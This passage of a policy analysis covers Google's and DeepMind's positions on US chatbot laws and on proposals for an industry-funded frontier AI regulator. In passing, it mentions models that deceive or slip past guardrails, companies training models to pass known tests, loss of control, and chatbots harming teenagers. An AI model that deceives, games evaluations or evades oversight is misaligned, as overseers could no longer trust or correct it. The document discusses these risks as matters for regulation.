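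Opinions differed on how much the exemption covered. Jai Jaisimha, co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI accountability, told legislators in March that "Google Gemini and Meta AI among others would be exempt". His testimony is in the file that opens with a letter from the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). He may have overstated the exemption's reach for Gemini's standalone app, which is a conversational service by any normal reading. His claim is more plausible for versions of Gemini inside other Google products.

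In February the state's consumer protection office asked legislators to rewrite the enforcement clause so that both it and the attorney general could act against violators. Google asked them to delete the clause. By March only the attorney general could sue, for at most $1,000 per violation and $1 million per company, according to the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group. Jaisimha pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon all let individuals sue over chatbots and that technology companies had stayed neutral on those provisions.

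Google had recently faced such lawsuits. In January 2026 it and Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a case brought by a Florida mother who alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Another group, Imua Alliance, mentioned the case in its testimony supporting the bill. The case may have had nothing to do with Google's request, since large companies routinely oppose private rights of action.

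Aidgentic, a small Hawaiian company that builds services on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, objected for the opposite reason. It complained that the bill made operators like itself answer for flaws that only the models' developers could fix. Google had told the White House in 2025 that responsibility should fall on whoever controls each step. Aidgentic applied the same principle and concluded that Google should bear more of the responsibility.

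### How much influence Google had in Hawaii

By March the bill exempted integrated chatbots and left enforcement to the attorney general, as Google had asked. The start date for companies' annual reports had also moved back a year. But legislators had added limits on targeted advertising and on profiling users to increase engagement. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so its lobbyists are unlikely to have written those parts.

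Google was not responsible for every change that critics disliked. The Young People's Alliance complained that the March text still let chatbots foster emotional dependence in children. In February, the state attorney general's office had recommended deleting a restriction on simulated emotional dependence because its wording was vague and might violate the First Amendment. Google had listed protection against romantic personas as a reason to support the bill.

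Google's trade associations disagreed with it. TechNet told legislators in March that the advertising and data provisions went beyond the bill's original purpose. NetChoice, another industry group that Google helps fund, opposed the bill and warned that the advertising limits would hurt small companies. CCIA (2026) also opposed it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026) lists Google among the supporters and CCIA among the opponents.

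Google's disagreement with CCIA and TechNet over SB 53 is a good reason not to treat either group's position on the bill as Google's own. Both groups also answer to Meta and other companies, and no public record shows Google directing them. Google could still be relying on these groups, which it helps fund, to attack the parts of the bill it dislikes while it appears cooperative.

Hawaii's governor signed the final version on 14 July 2026 (Green, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*, 2026). In its June white paper, Google had asked Congress for similar chatbot rules, including required disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient and bans on gamified rewards.

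### The fight over Colorado's law

Colorado's HB26-1263 was more contentious. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, reported in its newsletter *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that parents and advocates regarded it as "a bill written by Google lobbyists". The newsletter included no document to support this, and Colorado is not one of the three states where Transformer found that Google had declared its support. Google may well have lobbied on the bill, but that would not show that its lobbyists wrote it.

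Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after a chatbot sent her sexually explicit messages, urged Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. Her main objection was that a company could decide for itself which protections were "technically feasible". Google had used that phrase in Hawaii when it asked to delete a safety requirement it considered duplicative and not technically feasible.

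As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) left enforcement to the attorney general, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. Polis signed the bill on 29 May. In Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), supporters called it the strongest law of its kind in the country. The lawyers Fox and Shah suggested in *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (2026) that its exemptions might matter more. Nobody can test either view until the law takes effect in January 2027.

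### Whether Walker's office handles state bills alone

In Hawaii, at least, the global affairs office presented Google's position. Parsons testified on behalf of Google's "Government Affairs and Public Policy team", which is Karan Bhatia's team in Walker's office. Nobody from DeepMind submitted written testimony for the February hearing.

DeepMind may still have supplied some of the substance. Parsons described how Gemini avoids claiming to be sentient or imitating a human relationship with a child, and how it refers users to crisis services. The people who build Gemini must have told government affairs how these safeguards work. Google could comfortably support rules that resembled the safeguards its engineers had already built.

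The Hawaiian bill dealt with chatbots' psychological effects on users. In February 2026 the people who study those effects were still on DeepMind's responsibility team, and they were obvious candidates to testify. If legislators had heard from them, they could have asked whether a reminder every three hours works as well as one every hour. Google instead justified the longer interval by pointing to other states' laws. Since September that team has been in the global affairs organisation, so Walker can now decide himself whether to send its researchers to a hearing.

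### What the silence of DeepMind's leaders could mean

There is no public evidence of a rule barring DeepMind staff from discussing state bills. The 2024 employees' letter would be good evidence against such a rule if its DeepMind signatories still worked there, but the letter included former staff, so those signatories may have already left. Staff may have kept quiet even without a specific ban, because Google had tried to stop former employees from speaking before it dropped the attempt.

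DeepMind's leaders have had more freedom to speak publicly. Only weeks after Google's filing to the White House, Legg called for AGI to be regulated, so he could probably have commented on SB 53 too.

A division of labour explains most of the silence. Hassabis talks to heads of government, and a laboratory based in London has little reason to follow committee hearings in Hawaii. Nor would people expect him to have a view on details such as how often a chatbot should interrupt a teenager. He has also argued for years that rules for AI need to be international, so he may think that states are the wrong place to write them.

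SB 1047 is harder to explain this way. It concerned catastrophic misuse, which DeepMind had studied closely, and Google's letter made the company's opposition public. Hassabis may have agreed with Google that the bill was badly designed, as several respected AI scientists did. Or he may have supported parts of it but decided that a public quarrel would weaken his influence at Google, which would fit his stated preference for "a seat at the table". Either way, Newsom heard Google's objections but did not learn whether Hassabis shared them.

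## The 2026 proposals for a frontier AI regulator

On 25 June 2026, Kent Walker announced a Google white paper that proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). On 14 July, Demis Hassabis published an essay proposing a Standards Body. Each would be a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. Hassabis went further than the company by proposing that models should eventually have to pass the body's tests and by raising the possibility of a coordinated slowdown.

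### The June executive order and the restrictions on Anthropic

The White House had been wavering over how closely to examine new models. A draft executive order in May would have given federal agencies 90 days to test the models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Donald Trump postponed the signing after the White House invited AI executives to attend, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

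On 2 June Trump signed a version with a shorter, voluntary process, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, based on their cyber capabilities. The order explicitly did not authorise a compulsory licence.

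Ten days later the government took a much harsher step and imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks without any established procedure, Axios reported. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. Both companies considered the government's actions excessive, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026).

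Any permanent regulator would have to avoid looking like a licensing agency. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing in early July, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

### How FINRA works

Walker and Hassabis both cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by its members, that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules with the force of law, examines firms and punishes violations. A firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, and then to a federal court. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them, as Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

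Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing. The model appeals for AI mostly because a private body can pay staff more than a federal agency can, and can usually change its rules faster. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress will let a civil servant earn.

The obvious drawback is that the regulated companies pay the regulator. FINRA's main protection is its board, which has 12 governors from outside the industry and 10 from inside it. The other protection is SEC supervision, which works only if the SEC is willing to overrule FINRA.

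### Google's white paper

Google wanted AI companies to fund the FARO so that it could hire experts, some with security clearances, at market salaries. The board would include independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions Google did not specify. It would balance safety and security against innovation and "speed to market in a global race". Google suggested that the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department supervise the FARO.

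A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google proposed temporarily defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training. The FARO or the standards agency NIST would soon replace that threshold with a test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and to give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

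The FARO would start by checking procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an independent auditor would assess each year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, developers "could be required" to submit the models themselves for audit.

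It is unclear how much of this would be compulsory. FARO membership sounds automatic, and Google described FINRA and its other precedents as bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". But one of those precedents, the American Medical Association, is an odd choice because doctors can practise without joining it. Walker (2026) also called the audits "voluntary" when he announced the paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google listed no penalties, did not explain what would happen if a company failed an audit, and did not clearly give the FARO the power to stop a release.

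The early audits would also be fairly lenient. Google wanted auditors to work from standard sets of documents, such as model cards, which companies already publish. An auditor who reads only agreed documents will have trouble discovering that a team skipped a test. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, as clients do in ordinary audits. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, which makes sense for security flaws. Google had accepted closer scrutiny in Europe, where it must send the AI Office test results and give independent evaluators access to its models.

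Google hoped other countries would sign reciprocity agreements, so that a model verified by the FARO would be "automatically verified" there too. This is the company's "test once, run everywhere" idea from March 2025, with an industry-funded body in place of the home government.

Google had softened its language on state laws. In 2025 it had explicitly asked the White House for federal preemption. Now it wrote that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters of national security, but it did not ask Congress to override any state law. It also claimed to have supported state legislation requiring frontier safety frameworks. That claim overstates its record in California, where it fought SB 1047 and did not appear among the supporters of SB 53, though it may have been referring to bills in other states.

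For everyday AI, Google wanted the government to apply existing law and amend it where necessary. But it accepted some new federal mandates, including rules for chatbots that talk to children and a requirement to watermark AI-generated media, for instance with DeepMind's SynthID. It asked for faster approval of power lines and again defended training on public data as fair use, but did not repeat its 2025 request to shield developers from responsibility for misuse.

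The white paper is a real change from the 2025 filing, in which Google complained that policymakers paid too much attention to risk. But Google still wrote that "the greatest risk of all" would be missing out on AI's benefits, much as Sundar Pichai had told the Paris summit.

### Hassabis's essay

Hassabis sounded more worried when he explained why a regulator was necessary. He thought AGI was probably only a few years away and that a commercial and geopolitical race was pushing AI ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He argued that people could solve the technical problems, but only if they took enough time, and "as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that".

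Under his plan, a model would go through these steps:

1. The Standards Body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks, which it updates regularly. A model that meets them counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it with federal agencies and the national laboratories, for instance for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.
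4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", they become compulsory, and a frontier model has to pass before deployment in the United States.

The first two steps would add little to what Trump's order had already invited companies to do, and the 30-day period is the same. The last step would make clearance mandatory, which the order did not authorise.

Some of the tests would look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safety guardrails. Hassabis also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning in text that evaluators can read. The body would consult the companies on its tests at first, but would later write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass.

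Hassabis wrote that the system could be "ratcheted up" if the danger grows, as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say who would decide whether a slowdown was necessary. Competitors who agree to slow down together might break antitrust law, which is presumably why Thomas wants Congress to write an exception for cooperation on safety.

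Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, among the independents. Thomas argued instead that board members need judgment and political skill more than scientific fame. He may be right, because the staff would design the tests, while the board would have to stand up to a company that wanted to release a model anyway.

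### The two proposals compared

| Point | FARO (white paper) | Standards Body (essay) |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Membership appears automatic. Audits are voluntary at first and could become compulsory | Review is voluntary at first. Later, frontier models must pass |
| Power to delay | None stated. The company attests that it followed its framework | A model that fails the compulsory test cannot be deployed in the US. The body might also coordinate a slowdown |
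| Loss of control | Not among the named risks | Tests for deception and for bypassing guardrails |
| Board independence | Independent and industry members, with no stated majority | Independent majority, as Hassabis told Axios |
| International reach | Other countries accept models that the FARO has verified | Covers models from any country, and could lead to shared international standards |
| Preemption | Federal lead on national security, with no explicit request to override state laws | Not mentioned |

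The proposals don't contradict each other. A FARO could adopt every test that Hassabis wanted, and Google left room for compulsory audits of models later. But most of the stronger powers appear only in the essay, including the duty to pass, the slowdown, secret tests and seats for open-source developers. Only the white paper proposes annual audits of a company's procedures and automatic recognition abroad.

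It is hard to explain why Google's proposal omits loss of control. Google linked to DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which has a threshold for models that might undermine human control, but limited the FARO's benchmarks to cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It had also left out loss of control in March 2025. A company's own framework could still cover the risk, and the FARO would check whether the company followed it. But if a developer ignored the risk, the FARO would have no commitments on it to check.

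Hassabis proposed a body that might slow AI development. That possible slowdown is the hardest part of the essay to reconcile with Google's earlier lobbying against checkpoints on model development.

### Who led

Google's white paper came out 19 days before the essay. But Hassabis had already spent months briefing governments and rival laboratories, so he must have started well before Walker's announcement. He had also called for a US-led standards body at the G7 lunch, eight days before the white paper. These events don't show whether the plan he described in private already resembled FINRA.

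The model may not have originated with either man. Thomas had proposed a supervised self-regulatory organisation for AI in April. Google's white paper links to a Lawfare article, probably his, arguing that AI companies should regulate each other, so someone at Google had evidently read about the idea. Hassabis could also have read about it, or heard of it from colleagues.

DeepMind contributed to the company's version, a white paper that Google said drew on the laboratory's "frontier governance work", including lessons from applying the safety framework. Google had not given the laboratory such credit in its 2025 filing. DeepMind's staff may have drafted part of the white paper, or Walker's office may have only used what they had published.

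Hassabis's essay did not mention the FARO, although Google had proposed it less than three weeks earlier. Axios called the essay a "personal manifesto", but Hassabis signed it as chief executive of Google DeepMind, and few readers would separate his personal views from his position. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, called the 30-day review and the later duty to pass "Google's proposal", but Google had not proposed a duty to pass.

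Most likely, people in both groups had agreed on the basic design, and Hassabis was free to add stronger powers in his own name. If the company had disliked his plan, it probably wouldn't have published something so similar just before it. But if it had fully agreed, it could have included the duty to pass in the white paper.

### Walker's interview

Two weeks after the essay, Walker had a good opportunity to endorse its stronger parts. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas questioned him about the white paper in *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), a Lawfare podcast published on 28 July. Frazier cited a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as evidence that companies were losing control of their systems.

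Frazier asked whether Google was thinking too small and whether this was the time for a "kill switch", an idea that had just reached Congress. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

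Walker avoided the question. He said the FARO would complement testing by classified agencies and the national laboratories, and that a "lighter touch approach" would keep American models at the cutting edge. When Frazier returned to the kill switch at the end, Walker replied that the goal was to build safe models and never reach the "break glass" moment, which did not answer Frazier's question about what to do if that goal failed.

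He also did not address loss of control directly. He named the same risks as the white paper: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber. He called for regulating "outputs, not inputs" and warned against micromanaging the science. A coordinated slowdown would be very hard to reconcile with that principle.

Walker came a little closer to Hassabis on testing. He imagined a body that could "go in and assess" whether models met its standards, which sounds more demanding than reading model cards. But he compared its approval to the Good Housekeeping seal, a mark that manufacturers can do without. He also welcomed plans for American talks with China on AI and thought work on American and international standards could go on in parallel.

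Walker, the company's head of global affairs, never mentioned Hassabis's essay in the interview. Frazier didn't ask about it, so this is weak evidence of disagreement. Still, Washington was discussing the essay at the time, and Walker described a regulator like the white paper's, with no clear power to delay a release.

### Criticisms and replies

Hassabis's essay drew unusually broad praise. Elon Musk called it a good starting point, Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, saw merit in it. Martin Peers of The Information doubted that the praise would achieve much.

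Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency could block dangerous models from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark nonetheless called Hassabis's framework "excellent", presumably because any outside testing would be progress.

Yoshua Bengio objected to the voluntary start. According to Kahn, he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, with independent audits. Hassabis had already partly addressed this, writing that the duty to pass "could quickly follow" once the tests were good enough, and he also supported outside auditors. But he gave no date and did not specify who would judge the tests or by what standard.

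That condition could take a long time to meet. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled. Benchmarks become too easy, results are reported without their uncertainty, and a certificate goes out of date when the model changes. If the duty to pass has to wait for robust tests, a company that disliked the duty could delay it for years by finding flaws in the tests. Bengio's roadmap would prevent this by setting a deadline, but weak tests might then become compulsory. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than a single model at a single moment. Their approach is closer to Google's starting point than to Hassabis's end point.

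FINRA's record is another difficulty. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring brokers over investors, and Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement, thought its fines were so low that some large firms preferred paying them to obeying the rules. Kahn also cites an analysis by the consultancy SLCG. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG identified at least 13 that deserved the label.

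Thomas replied that better design could prevent much of this. He said independent governors should outnumber industry's by two or three, and the supervising agency should be able to write a rule itself if the organisation fails to. He would also collect the money from companies that supply computing power instead of from AI developers, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold funds. Google would pay either way, since it supplies computing power and develops AI. Its white paper included neither an independent majority nor this kind of levy.

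Nguyen and colleagues didn't think the composition of the board was enough. They compared the arrangement to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid for their ratings. They argued that no industry money should influence the definition of "safe", though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (2026) likewise argued that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role and cannot replace public oversight.

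Frazier instead worried that an AI body might end up slow and bureaucratic, telling Walker that the SEC had tightened its hold on FINRA over the years. Walker answered that the body's designers should learn from earlier ones, but he did not specify a board or an amount of government control. The Cato Institute (2026) saw the SEC's authority over consequential decisions as a public backstop and thought the model could suit specific AI problems such as cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) defended the idea, arguing that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking.

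Gregory Gondwe, who studies journalism and AI, criticised the white paper in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), arguing that Google reserved a new institution for dramatic dangers such as cyberattacks and left everyday harm to existing law. Existing law works best when one person can point to one illegal act, but a local newspaper may lose readers because chatbots summarise its reporting, even if no chatbot clearly copies an article.

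Google partly answered this by accepting new rules for chatbots and suggesting stronger unemployment insurance if AI destroyed jobs. Walker told Frazier that each problem needed its own approach. Neither the rules nor the insurance would do much for the newspaper, but a body built to test models for bioweapons might not help it either. Competition and copyright law may address Gondwe's complaint better.

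He made more practical suggestions for the FARO itself: a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between the regulator and the companies. He also objected to automatic recognition abroad, because countries in Africa and elsewhere would be accepting a test that American companies had helped write. Language failures or dependence on foreign cloud services might matter more to those countries than frontier security.

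Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap". The suspicion is reasonable. Google's flagship Gemini model was late that July, so a pause would have hurt Google less than it hurt a rival that was ready to release. Large companies also have the lawyers and testers to handle certification. But Hassabis had wanted more time long before that delay, and he would have exempted all models below the frontier, including most work by startups and universities.

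### The Treasury plan and the bills in Congress

Within days of the essay, news emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan that broadly matched Hassabis's recommendations. Bessent wanted an independent regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC, according to Claims Journal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The similarity does not show that Bessent copied Hassabis's recommendations, since Hassabis had been briefing the administration and Google had named the Treasury as a possible supervisor.

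Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, planned to lobby policymakers in Washington the following week. Such a trip may not appear in Google's lobbying disclosures. On this subject, he was doing some of the work that the global affairs office usually does.

The administration then drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that the effort had stalled by late August. Thomas thinks a president could start a voluntary version without Congress, but that making membership compulsory and the rules binding would require legislation.

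In June a bipartisan group in the House released a different design, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private auditors, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditors would report to the center. In July two of the sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

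The House audits resemble the ones in Google's white paper, except that they would be compulsory from the start and the results would go to a government agency. Google's lobbyists raised the Great American AI Act with Congress in the second quarter of 2026, but it is unclear whether they supported the audits, tried to weaken them or asked for the FARO instead.

In September the Senate came closer to Hassabis's idea of a binding test. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

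The negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

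This bargain would have given Google the preemption it requested in 2025, in exchange for a government power that it had not offered in its white paper. Google does not seem to have said publicly whether it would accept.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and others rejected half of the bargain (ARI, 2026). They insisted that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards, and they wanted states to keep the power to add their own rules. A body like the FARO would have met the first demand only if its supervisor wrote the standards. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on a separate AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

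The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of September, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election. Hassabis had hoped his Standards Body would be running before the end of the year, but by early December neither Congress nor the White House appeared to have created it or a FARO.

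### Hassabis and Manyika in the autumn

Hassabis kept speaking about the risks after he became DeepMind's chair in August. At a summit hosted by King Charles in Scotland in September, he said that AGI was a few years away. Nobody made any commitments there, according to *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026). In Dublin the next month, he described recent incidents as "early warning shots" (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026). He also spoke of balancing regulation with opportunity (The Irish Times, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026), which Walker could just as easily have said.

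In October, James Manyika, who belongs to neither group, told Bloomberg that AI was too important not to regulate, a slogan that also appears in the white paper. He added that "any risk of existential crises" had to be taken seriously, and that AI's capabilities should not outrun people's ability to manage the risks (Kanchwala 2026, *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*). He had already signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the belief was not new. But his warning was much starker than anything in the company's own proposal, which had limited the FARO's benchmarks to cyberattacks and weapons.
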